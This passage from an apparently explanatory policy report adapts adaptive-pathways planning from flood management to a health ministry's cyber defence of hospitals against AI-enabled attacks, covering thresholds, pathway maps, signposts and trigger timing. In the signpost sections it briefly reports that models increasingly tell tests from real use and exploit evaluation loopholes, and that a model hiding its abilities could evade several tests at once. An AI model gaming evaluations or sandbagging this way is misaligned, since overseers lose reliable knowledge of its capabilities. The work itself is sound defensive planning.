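The patching studies measured what AI models can do, rather than how many people lose money or medical care as a result. Planners can likewise write a *capability threshold*, which specifies something an AI model can do, or a *risk threshold*, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. An example of a risk threshold is the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours.

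*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out the case for both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Risk thresholds deal directly with what society cares about, whereas a capability threshold may restrict a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one. Risk thresholds also let regulators compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same units. And a company that has to set its limit beforehand will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

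The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risks from AI reliably. There have been few incidents, and companies know their models while governments know more about attackers. A company that has to keep its estimated risk below a limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. Someone must also decide how much harm is acceptable, although Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already do this implicitly whenever they release a model.

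They propose that companies use both. A company would define a risk threshold, use a risk model to find the capability at which the risk would exceed it, and then rely mainly on that capability threshold for decisions. The ministry can do the same, using its limit of 5 per cent of hospitals as the risk threshold and deriving the capability threshold x* from it. Testers can check whether AI capabilities have reached x* before any hospital has been harmed.

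AI companies have often published capability thresholds without showing this derivation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. Thresholds also differ between companies. Anterola and colleagues found that, as of July 2026, OpenAI's cyber thresholds referred to what a model can do and Google DeepMind's to additional expected harm, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

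Companies also often fail to say whether a threshold assumes a novice or an expert attacker, as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) observes. An expert with a mediocre model may do more damage than a novice with a good one, so whether a threshold has been crossed can depend on which attacker it assumes.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives five criteria for choosing a *tripwire*, a capability that should trigger strong protections:

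- There is a plausible account of how a model with the capability would add to the risks that society already faces.
- Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult measures.
- Without those measures, the potential damage is very high, with a real chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is clear enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that people could actually run.
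- The capability might arrive fairly soon.

Two of Karnofsky's proposed tripwires concern cyberattacks. One is AI that could raise a moderately resourced state's hacking abilities to the level of the top intelligence services. The other is AI that could dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable new flaws and exploits. Karnofsky thinks the argument that these two could cause very high damage is weaker than it is for some of the other candidates.

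The damage criterion is too strict for the health ministry, since long outages at 11 hospitals would cost far less than $10 billion. Karnofsky sets the threshold high because the response might include delaying an AI model with large benefits. The ministry would only be buying better defences, so it can act on a smaller threat. The criterion about difficult measures is more useful to the ministry, which would have little need to plan a trigger years ahead if it could install a defence in a week. For a limit eval, it could have testers run an open-weight model against a replica of a hospital's network.

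### Why the limit moves

Unlike the sea, attackers look for weak spots in the defences, and defenders respond, so x* can change in either direction while the AI models stay the same. In Karnofsky's words, "No AI risk is only about AI." If AI made fraud easier, for example, the first losses might lead banks to invest in better detection, which would limit later losses.

Defenders can raise x* by adopting stronger controls, like Zero Energy's, or by giving attackers less time, as Mozilla did by moving to weekly releases. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Xiao and colleagues see a more lasting remedy in rewriting critical software in programming languages that prevent whole classes of flaws.

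Defenders can also use AI to find flaws first. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, 14 of them severe, and Mozilla shipped fixes in Firefox 148. But 15 of the 18 patches that Xiao and colleagues later used to test exploits came from the same release. Each fix protects the people who install it but gives attackers information about the software of those who haven't. Finding flaws faster can therefore raise x* for someone whose browser updates every week and lower it for a hospital whose scanner is updated twice a year.

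The ministry should record the date of its estimate and the defences it assumed, and repeat the calculation when either side changes, much as the Environment Agency did for London's river walls.

### The hospitals' tipping point

The ministry can now estimate its own x*, again using illustrative numbers. Suppose criminals make 30 serious attempts on the hospitals each year. The hospitals have offline backups and install patches routinely, so only one attempt in ten causes an outage of more than a day. That makes about three hospitals a year, well below the limit of 10.

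A hundred attempts a year would cause 10 long outages on average, but the number varies by chance, and more than 10 hospitals would have a long outage in about four years out of ten. That would miss the objective, which applies to every year. With 60 attempts, the average is six, and more than 10 hospitals would have a long outage in only about one year in 30. The ministry accepts that chance and treats 60 attempts a year as the most that its present defences can handle.

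Even 60 may be too many, because the calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently and hits a different hospital. If many hospitals use the same records software, one flaw in it could cause a dozen outages in a week.

The ministry then must link the number of attempts to what AI can do. Attempts are rare now because each one takes skilled labour, which few criminals have. The ministry's experts expect more than 60 a year once an open-weight model completes, without help, an intrusion that would take an expert 20 hours. This level of capability is the assumed x*. The ministry specifies an open-weight model because criminals can run one on their own computers, where no company can block them. It measures difficulty in expert hours because testers can estimate those for a simulated network.

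The assumed x* also depends on the hospitals' defences. If better backups meant that only one attempt in 20 caused a long outage, the hospitals could handle about 120 attempts a year instead of 60, and only a more capable model would push them past that limit.

By 2026 such a capability was no longer remote. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones, a 20-hour intrusion, in one of 10 attempts. The evaluators had given the model initial access to a deliberately vulnerable network. The ministry doesn't count the result, because it takes "unaided" to mean that the model finds its own way in, and it wants to see success against defences like its hospitals'. The nine failures are less reassuring than these limits of the test, because Moonshot later released the weights,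 and a criminal who can run the model cheaply can keep trying.

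## Mapping the route from generic to tailored measures

The health ministry now has an estimate of when its generic defences will stop being enough, but it also needs to know which measures should follow them and in what order. Planners work this out on a *pathways map*, which looks like a metro map. Each line represents a measure and ends where that measure reaches its tipping point. Interchanges show where planners can switch to another measure. The lines run through time, so planners can only move forward along them.

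To draw the map, planners list the possible measures, estimate a tipping point and a lead time for each, and drop the ones that achieve too little. They then join the measures that can follow one another and remove sequences that are impossible or cost too much. The lead times limit how long planners can delay a switch. Finally, planners score the remaining pathways on cost, side effects and whatever else matters to them.

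### Keeping ships moving on the Waas

Dutch researchers tried this on the Waas, an invented river modelled on a branch of the Rhine. Ships carry most of the area's bulk goods, but in dry spells the water is too shallow for them. Over the previous 25 years, they had been unable to sail for an average of 29 days a year, a figure based on real Dutch data. The target was to cut this to about 7 days, or 2 per cent of the year, and a policy failed if it missed the target four years in a row.

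The researchers ran each policy through 30 simulated futures from 2000 to 2100, combining three climate scenarios (no, moderate and severe change) with ten weather sequences. The existing policy failed under all three scenarios in 2003, the earliest year the four-year rule allowed, so the area needed a new measure immediately.

Of the four candidate measures, switching to medium-sized ships worked only until 2004. Small-scale dredging, which deepens the river, worked until much later in the century, though it did less well under severe climate change. Large-scale dredging and switching to small ships worked for the full century in every scenario.

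The researchers preferred to start with small-scale dredging rather than a measure that would last a century. Small ships would require a large investment at the start, and large-scale dredging would do more than the river needed for decades. Either would also commit the area to one solution. Small-scale dredging is fairly cheap, has few harmful side effects and leaves three ways to continue: dredging on a larger scale, switching to small ships, or adding medium-sized ships to the dredging. Most pathways that began with medium-sized ships cost too much for the year or so that they gained.

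The plan also included preparatory actions. Officials would measure how often the river ran low and find places to put the dredged soil. If the next tipping point approached, they could require shipping companies to replace ageing vessels with smaller ones. All these results come from a simplified model, so they illustrate the reasoning behind a map but are not evidence that the plan would work on a real river.

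### When there are too many pathways to draw

A planner can compare four measures by hand. *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) considers 20 measures against flooding on the same river, from higher dikes to floating houses. Choosing three of the 20 in order gives 6,840 possible sequences, before anyone decides what should trigger each step.

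They therefore used a computer search to test 1,000 pathways, each in 200 simulated futures. It scored each pathway on its average cost, damage and number of deaths, and on how much each of these varied between futures. A pathway dropped out if another was at least as good on all six scores and better on at least one, which left eleven pathways.

The cheaper pathways among the 11 gave less protection, but some were nearly as effective as the most expensive ones at a much lower average cost. The costs of these pathways varied more from one future to another. The search cannot show whether this trade-off is worthwhile, because that depends on how willing a government is to risk unexpected costs.

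The resulting map also shows which options remain after each first step. If planners raise the dikes half a metre higher than needed to withstand a once-in-500-years flood, that is enough for 50 to 75 years. They can then choose between stronger dikes and floating homes. If they start with a small or medium widening of the river, that is enough for only a few years, and the next step on the map is to teach residents how to evacuate.

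The ministry can start mapping without a computer search. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 238 papers and found that planners typically start with a rough map based on expert judgement and add detailed models where they need them. Only 36 of the papers scored pathways quantitatively, half of them with cost-benefit analysis. Haasnoot and colleagues caution against looking for one best pathway, since the purpose of the map is to have alternatives ready. They also found that few pathways have been fully carried out, so there is little evidence about how well the later steps work in practice.

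### Lock-in and transfer costs

A measure creates *lock-in* if it makes the alternatives impossible or much more expensive. The extra cost of moving from one measure to another is the *transfer cost*, which planners can include in the price of a pathway:

cost of pathway = cost of first measure + transfer cost + cost of second measure

In a worked example based on the Waal, the real river on which the fictional Waas is modelled, the best first measure depends on how far ahead the plan looks. The river floods when its flow exceeds 14,000 cubic metres per second. Either a low dike or a slight widening of the river would raise that limit to 17,000, and both together would raise it to 20,000. Over 40 years, one measure is enough, and the low dike gives the best return. Over 80 years, the river needs both, and the best pathway is to widen it first and add the dike later.

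Building the dike first and widening the river later produces the same dike and the same wider river, but it costs more. Once a dike protects the land behind it, people build there, so widening the river later means moving both the dike and the houses. This cost still matters when it is postponed. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year (the rate at which planners mark down future costs), a fixed cost 40 years away counts for 31 per cent of its full amount today. If the cost grows by 2 per cent a year because the area is getting richer, it counts for 68 per cent.

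The ranking also depends on whether planners count the ecological benefits of a wider river. If they don't, the low dike becomes the better first step again. Still, an evaluation that stops after 40 years can favour a cheap measure because it leaves out the later cost of changing course. A planning rule that keeps houses off land the river may need would reduce that cost.

Starting small is also risky because the money for the next step may never arrive. Haasnoot and colleagues describe flood planning for the Hutt River in New Zealand, where residents asked for the most drastic option in the near term, moving people away to make room for the river. The funding was available then and might not have been later. A health ministry that receives a one-off grant after a bad attack would have the same reason to buy its most expensive measure early.

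### The hospitals' map

The hospitals' generic base consists of offline backups, 30-day patching and network segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. The ministry is considering three tailored measures:

- *Emergency patching* means installing urgent fixes within 72 hours. It counters attackers who use AI to turn a published fix into a working attack within days, and it takes 3 months to set up.
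- *Provider-level filtering* protects devices that are waiting for a fix. The company that provides a hospital's internet connection blocks traffic that exploits a known flaw in the device. This takes 6 months to set up.
- *Device replacement* gets rid of equipment that nobody can patch, such as an old scanner whose manufacturer no longer supports it. Replacing these devices in all 200 hospitals takes 36 months.

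To find the tipping points, the ministry looks at how attacks succeed. Suppose 40 of every 100 serious attempts reach clinical systems. Of these, 22 use flaws that have a fix the hospital has not installed, 12 use device flaws that have no fix, and 6 get in by other means, such as stolen passwords. Backups get three quarters of the affected hospitals running again within a day, so 10 of the 100 attempts cause a long outage.

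The ministry tolerates an average of six long outages a year, so the number of attempts it can handle is

attempts per year = 6 ÷ share of attempts that cause a long outage

This gives a limit of 6 ÷ 0.10, or 60, for the generic base, as before. Emergency patching would stop 20 of the 22 attempts that rely on missing fixes. Only 20 in 100 would then reach clinical systems and 5 would cause a long outage, which raises the limit to 120. Filtering would stop another 4, raising the limit to 150. New devices that receive regular fixes would stop all 12 attempts that use devices without a fix. Combined with emergency patching but not filtering, they would raise the limit to 300.

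| Measure | Enough up to (attempts a year) | Lead time | What can follow | Preparatory action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic base | 60 | Already in place | Any of the three tailored measures | None |
| Emergency patching, added to the base | 120 | 3 months | Filtering or device replacement | List every device and its software, and agree who may order a restart |
| Filtering, added to emergency patching | 150 | 6 months | Device replacement | Sign a standby contract and record each device's normal traffic |
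| Device replacement, added to emergency patching | 300 | 36 months | A measure not yet on the map | Require security updates for the whole life of every new device |

The table leaves out filtering and device replacement as first steps because they perform poorly. Filtering alone would raise the limit only from 60 to about 67, and device replacement alone would raise it to about 86. Emergency patching raises it further and is ready sooner. After patching, the ministry can replace the devices directly or use filtering in the meantime. Filtering is worth its cost only if attempts are likely to exceed 120 a year before the new devices are ready. Either way, the ministry has to order the devices long before the measure in use reaches its limit.

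The least certain figure is the 20 attempts in 100 that emergency patching would stop. The Firefox tests by Ament and colleagues suggest that criminals could attack before a 72-hour deadline. If emergency patching stopped only 10, the limit would be 80 instead of 120. The ministry might then want filtering much sooner, or a shorter deadline.

The limits are also expressed in attempts a year, which the ministry can't know in advance. To find x*, it linked 60 attempts to a particular AI capability, and its experts would have to make similar estimates for 120, 150 and 300. These estimates will be less reliable because they concern AI further from anything the experts have seen.

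The preparatory action for device replacement is the most urgent because hospitals keep buying equipment. Suppose they own 4,000 devices that nobody can patch. If each lasts ten years, the hospitals replace about 400 a year anyway. If they keep choosing models without security updates for another three years, they will have 1,200 fairly new devices that the ministry would have to scrap early. At $50,000 each, that is a transfer cost of up to $60 million. A purchasing rule that requires security updates avoids this for little more than the extra price of the models that have them.

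### Whether to add or replace

On this map the backups stay in place throughout, even though the ministry could drop them to pay for emergency patching, which stops more attacks. Without backups, the 20% of attempts that still reached clinical systems would all cause a long outage. The limit would then be 6 ÷ 0.20, or 30 attempts a year, which is half of what the generic base can handle and the same number the hospitals already face.

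Backups and emergency patching work well together because they do different jobs. On the Waas, too, medium-sized ships alone failed within a year or so, but combined with small-scale dredging they met the target until the end of the century, even under severe climate change. In the flood study, Kwakkel and colleagues found that raising the dikes and widening the river worked better than raising the dikes alone. But adding earlier evacuation alarms to higher dikes was ineffective, so planners should test a combination before paying for it.

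Generic measures also help when a tailored one goes wrong. A hospital that installs fixes within 72 hours has less time to test them, and a faulty update could shut down many hospitals at once. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose error caused widespread disruption among its customers. Hospitals can switch to their backups immediately because, as Jackson notes, most measures of this kind work even if nobody knows who or what caused the incident.

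Replacing a measure makes sense when the new one does the same job better. Emergency patching replaces the 30-day routine for urgent fixes, while the routine continues for the rest. New devices that receive prompt fixes make most of the filtering unnecessary, so the ministry can let that contract end.

The calculation assumes that backups will work as well against the remaining attackers as they did against the old ones. That may be too optimistic, because attackers who can get past emergency patching may also be better at damaging backups or the systems that restore them. If backups rescued only half of the affected hospitals instead of three quarters, the limit with emergency patching would fall from 120 to 60, no better than the generic base today.

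### Several threats, the same staff

The ministry may also have to prepare for a disease outbreak caused by an AI-assisted attack, and it would draw a separate map for that. Plans that look feasible separately can be impossible to carry out together. Suppose each hospital has four technicians qualified to work on clinical equipment. Emergency patching keeps three of them on call and device replacement occupies two, so the hospital cannot do both. An outbreak would require another two to equip isolation wards and connect ventilators.

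Planners have little experience with this problem. Haasnoot and colleagues found that pathway studies seldom cover several interacting hazards and often assume a single planner who acts in everyone's interest. In the hospital example, device manufacturers, internet providers and hospital managers would each make their own decisions.

*Proposing DAPP-MR as a disaster risk management pathways framework* (Schlumberger, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method for such cases. Planners first draw pathways for each hazard and each sector separately. They then combine them in stages, looking for measures that conflict or that help with more than one problem. Their *Waas-MR* describes a version of the invented river with both floods and droughts, which affect farming, shipping and housing. A drought can make the effects of a flood worse. Similarly, a disease outbreak could make a computer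 failure at the hospitals more harmful by filling every bed.

Three threats with five pathways each give 125 combinations, and researchers have found combined pathways hard to analyse even with two hazards and four groups of decision-makers. The ministry can reduce the work by comparing its maps only where their measures need the same people or money at the same time.

The comparison should also count all the benefits of measures that help with more than one problem, such as the stronger defences against disease that Jackson includes among "dual-use protections". If the ministry scored these defences only against AI threats, it would undervalue them, because they also help against natural outbreaks. Ignoring the ecological benefits of a wider river made the low dike look better in the same way.

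In this example technicians are the bottleneck, so training a fifth one at each hospital is a preparatory action for both threats. Five are enough for emergency patching and device replacement together, but during an outbreak the hospital would need seven. The ministry should decide beforehand which work to pause in an outbreak. Device replacement is the best choice, since a short delay to new scanners does less harm than missing an urgent fix or leaving ventilators unconnected. However, pausing it for a six-month outbreak would extend the lead time from 36 months to 42.

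## Choosing what to watch

The hospitals' map expresses its limits as the number of serious attempts per year. By the time the ministry has counted those attempts, it may be too late to start a measure that takes months to set up. The ministry needs a signpost that changes earlier and that its own officials will believe.

### Five tests for a signpost

Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, developed five tests for signposts while working on the Dutch Delta Programme:

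- *Measurable*: someone can observe it.
- *Timely*: it changes early enough to leave time for the next measure.
- *Reliable*: it gives few false alarms and misses few real changes.
- *Convincing*: the people who must act trust the source and the method.
- *Connected to institutions*: it fits the way the responsible bodies make decisions.

A signpost that does well on one test often does badly on another. Global sea level is close to the cause of flooding, so it changes early and with little noise, but a mayor may not see what it has to do with the town's dike. Flood damage convinces people, but it changes late and rises when people build more houses. The Delta Programme therefore tracks signposts at several points between cause and effect. At its storm barriers it tracks alarms as well as closures, because alarms are more frequent and will probably show a change sooner.

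Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, write the trade-off as a product:

informativeness = relevance × observability

A signpost's relevance is how closely it follows the uncertainty that matters to the plan. Its observability is how well the available data reveal its true value. A signpost that scores near zero on either is almost useless. For example, the size of the once-in-a-century flood is highly relevant to a flood planner, but it would take far too long to observe enough such floods to see a trend.

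### Why the objective makes a poor signpost

People will judge the plan by the quantity named in its objective, so that seems the natural quantity to watch. *Transient scenarios for robust climate change adaptation* (Haasnoot, Schellekens and colleagues, 2015) tested this idea on the Rhine. It simulated the river's flow from 2001 to 2100, 20 times without climate change and 20 times under each of two climate scenarios. A signpost, meaning a quantity being watched, gave a signal when its value left the range of the 20 futures without climate change.

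Under the stronger scenario, the average flow from July to October had given a signal in half the futures by 2024. The extreme low flow expected once in ten years did not do so until 2078, and it also gave signals that later disappeared, which could confuse decision-makers. The number of times the national drought committee would have to meet was steadier, but it took until 2065 to give a signal in half the futures. Extremes are rare, so a change in them takes decades to distinguish from chance variation. Under moderate climate change, even the average summer flow never gave a signal in half the futures.

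People still watch for extreme events. The same researchers ran more than 50 sessions of a planning game in which students and water professionals managed an invented river. Players tended to act after floods, even when they had meant to act in advance. In one session with policy analysts from the Delta Programme, a participant concluded after 50 quiet years that nothing was happening and no measures were needed, but two floods followed within the next decade.

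The hospitals have the same difficulty. They now have about three long outages a year, from about 30 serious attempts. Suppose attempts double to 60 a year, the limit of the present defences. The ministry could look for this change every three months in either of two ways:

| What the ministry counts each quarter | Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm at 30 attempts a year | Chance of an alarm at 60 attempts a year |
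|---|---|---|---|
| Long outages | 3 or more | 4% | 19% |
| Serious attempts | 13 or more | 4% | 73% |

Both counts give a false alarm about once in six years, but the count of attempts is almost four times as likely to reveal the doubling in any one quarter. It does better only because there are ten attempts for every long outage. The count of attempts still shows a rise in attacks only after it has happened.

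### The candidates for AI threats

Planners can look for earlier signs in AI models themselves, in what attackers do with them, or in the state of society's defences.

| Signpost | Leads or lags attacks | Noise | Who controls the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability index | Leads, by an uncertain time | Moderate | Independent researchers | A model can improve at mathematics without improving at intrusion |
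| Task suites and simulated networks | Leads, often by months | High with few attempts per model | Government institutes | The hardest test becomes too easy, or lacks real defenders |
| Trials with novices | Leads, but results are slow | High in small trials | Researchers and AI companies | Newer models replace the ones tested |
| Reports of misuse | Lags | High | AI companies | Companies can't see what people do with downloaded models |
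| Incident reports required by law | Lags | Moderate if victims comply | Regulators | A new reporting rule can look like a wave of attacks |
| Measures of readiness | Neither, since they track the defences | Low, but often out of date | Governments and companies | Good plans on paper can hide poor practice |

A general index is the easiest measure to obtain. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points from January 2026. Each score's uncertainty is about as large as that gap. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scored 152, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, with an interval from 155 to 166. Some of the error is probably shared, so the difference may be more certain than the overlap suggests. The larger problem for a hospital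 planner is that the index is not specific to cybersecurity. It put open-weight models four months behind, whereas Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay using a version limited to cybersecurity.

Tests of hacking ability are more relevant, though the choice of test still matters. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, one is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, at four levels of difficulty. The other is the simulated networks. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed like a closed model from February 2026 on the narrow tasks, but like one from November 2025 on the networks. The networks are the better guide for the ministry because a real intruder also has to complete a long series of steps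 without getting stuck.

AISI also estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. This is close to what the ministry wants, but the trend is unstable. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The time horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Newer models then exceeded even the faster trend. The current level of a signpost like this is therefore safer to use than a forecast of next year's level.

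Trials with novices come closest to measuring what AI adds. Researchers give the same task to novices with and without an AI model and compare the results. These trials matter most in biology, where knowing the answer and doing the work are separate skills. AISI reports that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, but this doesn't establish that a novice with a model could carry out the laboratory work. Trials take time to recruit for and run, so the model tested may be out of date by the time the results appear.

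Reports of misuse concern real attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations. It finds well-documented cases of AI-enabled fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. A rise in a company's reports may reflect a larger investigations team rather than more misuse. Reports may also fall because attackers have moved to open-weight models, where the companies cannot see them.

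Legally required incident reports avoid that blind spot because they come from the victims. Hospitals usually can't tell whether an intruder used AI, but Raso and colleagues point out that a signpost need not separate two causes if both call for the same response. Emergency patching helps against both a skilled gang and a novice with a good model, so the ministry can count every serious attempt without determining who or what was behind it.

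Readiness indicators help show how severe a threat the defences can withstand, while the other signposts show how severe the threat is. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) sorts readiness indicators into three groups: vulnerability (conditions that expose a society to harm), coping capacity (resources for responding to a shock) and adaptive capacity (longer-term measures to reduce the risk). For cyberattacks, it suggests measuring a country's reliance on digital services, how quickly organisations install patches, and the supply of newly trained security staff.

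When they tried the framework on Australia using public data, they found no cybersecurity index with usable detail, and much of the information was old. Without a baseline, they couldn't say whether Australia's results were good enough. Some indicators were distant proxies, such as the number of users of GitHub, a site for sharing software, which they used to estimate the number of security professionals. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to companies and applied it to Microsoft's public documents, so Microsoft had written the evidence used to assess it. The ministry can get better evidence by inspecting its own hospitals. If it finds that only half of them install urgent fixes on time, it knows that its limit is lower than the one assumed in the map.

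### When tests stop being informative

A benchmark *saturates* when models reach its highest possible score, after which it can't distinguish a good model from a better one. This can happen quickly. Among the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, models had completed The Last Ones by April 2026 and Zero Energy, the hardest, by December.

A saturated test can still be useful for some triggers. A model that completes The Last Ones every time has clearly reached the 20-hour level that matters for the hospitals' generic defences, and the ministry doesn't need to know how far past that level it is. But the same test can't show when models are approaching the higher levels at which emergency patching or filtering would fail. For those, the ministry needs harder test networks ready before models master the current ones.

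The strongest models may also be missing from the data. Epoch AI lists an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind as unreleased and gives it no score. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Mythos 5, the closed model in its comparison, is not Anthropic's most capable. An index based on published scores therefore shows a minimum for what AI can do. The immediate danger to hospitals may be small, because criminals can't download an unreleased model. But defenders get less warning, because a public score can jump suddenly after months of progress that only the developer could see.

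Open-weight models can leave very little time between a test and general availability. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, came out on 23 July, only a week after the online release but at most four days before the planned release of the weights. AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, after the weights had come out in November.

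Even a timely test measures only what a model can do under the tester's conditions, not what attackers will do with it. AISI switched off the safeguards of the models that solved Zero Energy, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests could also miss dangerous abilities.

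Despite these limits, tests on simulated networks have persuaded at least one authority. A day after the Zero Energy results, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The centre had advised AISI on the harder networks, which probably made the result easier to accept. The health ministry could likewise ask hospital security staff to help design its test.

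### Combining signposts

No candidate passes all five tests, so planners usually need more than one. They then have to decide how many must give a signal before they act. Suppose there are three signposts. In a year when the ministry needs to switch measures, each has a 20 per cent chance of staying silent. In a year when it doesn't, each has a 10 per cent chance of giving a false alarm. If their errors are independent, the possible rules perform as follows:

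| Rule | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One signpost alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 1% | 27% |
| Two of three | 10% | 3% |
| All three | 49% | 0.1% |

Acting when any one of three signposts is triggered almost never misses a real change, but over ten years with no real change it has a 96 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two of the three lowers that chance to 25 per cent, and leads to fewer missed changes and fewer false alarms than relying on a single signpost. Requiring all three would miss about half the real changes.

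The best rule depends on what action the alarm triggers. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen suggest that a weak signal can be enough to start research or preparation, while large investments usually need a stronger one. If a false alarm only means that hospitals list their devices a year early, "any one" is a good rule. Replacing 4,000 devices early would cost far more, so "two of three" is better there.

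These figures hold only if the signposts are independent. Suppose two of the three draw on the same test and always agree. The "two of three" rule is then met exactly when that test gives a positive result, and the third signpost makes no difference. Missed alarms go back to 20 per cent and false alarms to 10 per cent. Raso and colleagues warn that dependent signposts give a false sense of confirmation. This risk is high for AI signposts, because different organisations test the same few models in similar ways. A model that hides its abilities could escape detection in several tests at once. The two governments' joint assessment of Kimi K3 likewise counts as one signal.

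A combined rule can also be slow. Suppose a test on a simulated network gives a signal in March, a company reports misuse in September and hospital incidents rise the following March. A "two of three" rule would start the measure in September, six months later than an "any one" rule. Planners should avoid a rule that delays action on an early signpost until a late one appears. For an expensive measure, a second test by another team on a different network is a better confirmation than a rise in attacks, because it can come before the damage.

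### The hospitals' signpost

The ministry tracks the longest intrusion, measured in expert hours, that the best open-weight model can complete without help. Its testers use networks that would take an expert 5, 10, 20 and 40 hours to break into, so they can see when models approach and pass the 20-hour level. They base the networks' defences on those of a typical hospital. They also use the same spending limit for each attempt, because otherwise a model could seem more capable only because the testers spent more on running it.

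The ministry counts a network as completed only if the model succeeds in at least half of its attempts. A few attempts aren't enough to judge this. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Four successes in 40 attempts would narrow that range to between 3 and 24 per cent. The ministry also records the first success on each network as a weak signal, enough to justify beginning cheap preparation.

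This signpost is measurable and fairly convincing, but it may come too late, because the test may happen only days before criminals can download the model, or even afterwards. The ministry therefore also tests closed models on the same networks, since they usually reach a given level some months before open-weight models do. It uses the closed-model results as an early warning and keeps the open-weight result as the signpost.

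Attack reports are a check on the tests of AI models. Every hospital must report serious attempts, and the ministry investigates if there are 13 or more in a quarter. If attempts rise before any model passes the test for a 20-hour intrusion, the experts may have been wrong to think that criminals would need a model that capable. The ministry should then start emergency patching without waiting for a model to pass. If a model passes but attempts don't rise, the ministry should still act, because criminals may need a few months to put the model to use.

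The alarm level of 13 assumes that attempts are independent, but one gang might attack eight hospitals in a weekend through the same records software. That could set off the alarm in an otherwise ordinary quarter. Before treating a high count as a trend, the ministry's analysts should check how many separate campaigns it includes. A single large campaign still deserves a response.

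## Setting the trigger value

The health ministry tracks the length, in expert hours, of the longest intrusion that the best open-weight model can complete without help. It expects its generic defences to fail when that length reaches 20 hours. The trigger value must be below 20 hours, by a margin that depends on the lead time of the next measure and on how fast the threat grows.

### The timing rule

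Call the tipping point x* and the lead time L. A threat that rises steadily by r a month rises by rL while planners get the new measure ready, so they should start at

trigger value = x* − rL

The town's trigger of 80 centimetres for its storm barrier came from this rule.

The length of the tasks that AI models can complete has grown by doubling instead. If it doubles every d months, it doubles L/d times during the lead time, which multiplies it by 2^(L/d). To reach x* only when the new measure is ready, it has to start from

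trigger value = x* × 2^(−L/d)

Suppose d is 5 months. Provider-level filtering takes 6 months to set up, and in that time the length doubles 1.2 times, growing by a factor of 2.3. Dividing 20 hours by 2.3 gives a trigger value of 8.7 hours.

The ministry uses the 20-hour limit for all three tailored measures. On its map, filtering and device replacement come after emergency patching, which would raise the limit, but the ministry isn't sure emergency patching will stop as many attacks as assumed on the map. Suppose also that the best open-weight model can now complete a 5-hour intrusion.

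| Measure | Lead time | Doublings in that time | Trigger value | When models reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patching | 3 months | 0.6 | 13.2 hours | In 7 months |
| Filtering | 6 months | 1.2 | 8.7 hours | In 4 months |
| Device replacement | 36 months | 7.2 | 8 minutes | 26 months ago |

A planner who assumed steady growth would instead set the trigger for filtering at 17 hours. Over the past five months the length has grown from 2.5 hours to 5, or half an hour a month, and at that rate it would grow by 3 hours in six months. But if the length keeps doubling every five months, it will go from 17 hours to 20 in about five weeks, and filtering will arrive almost five months late.

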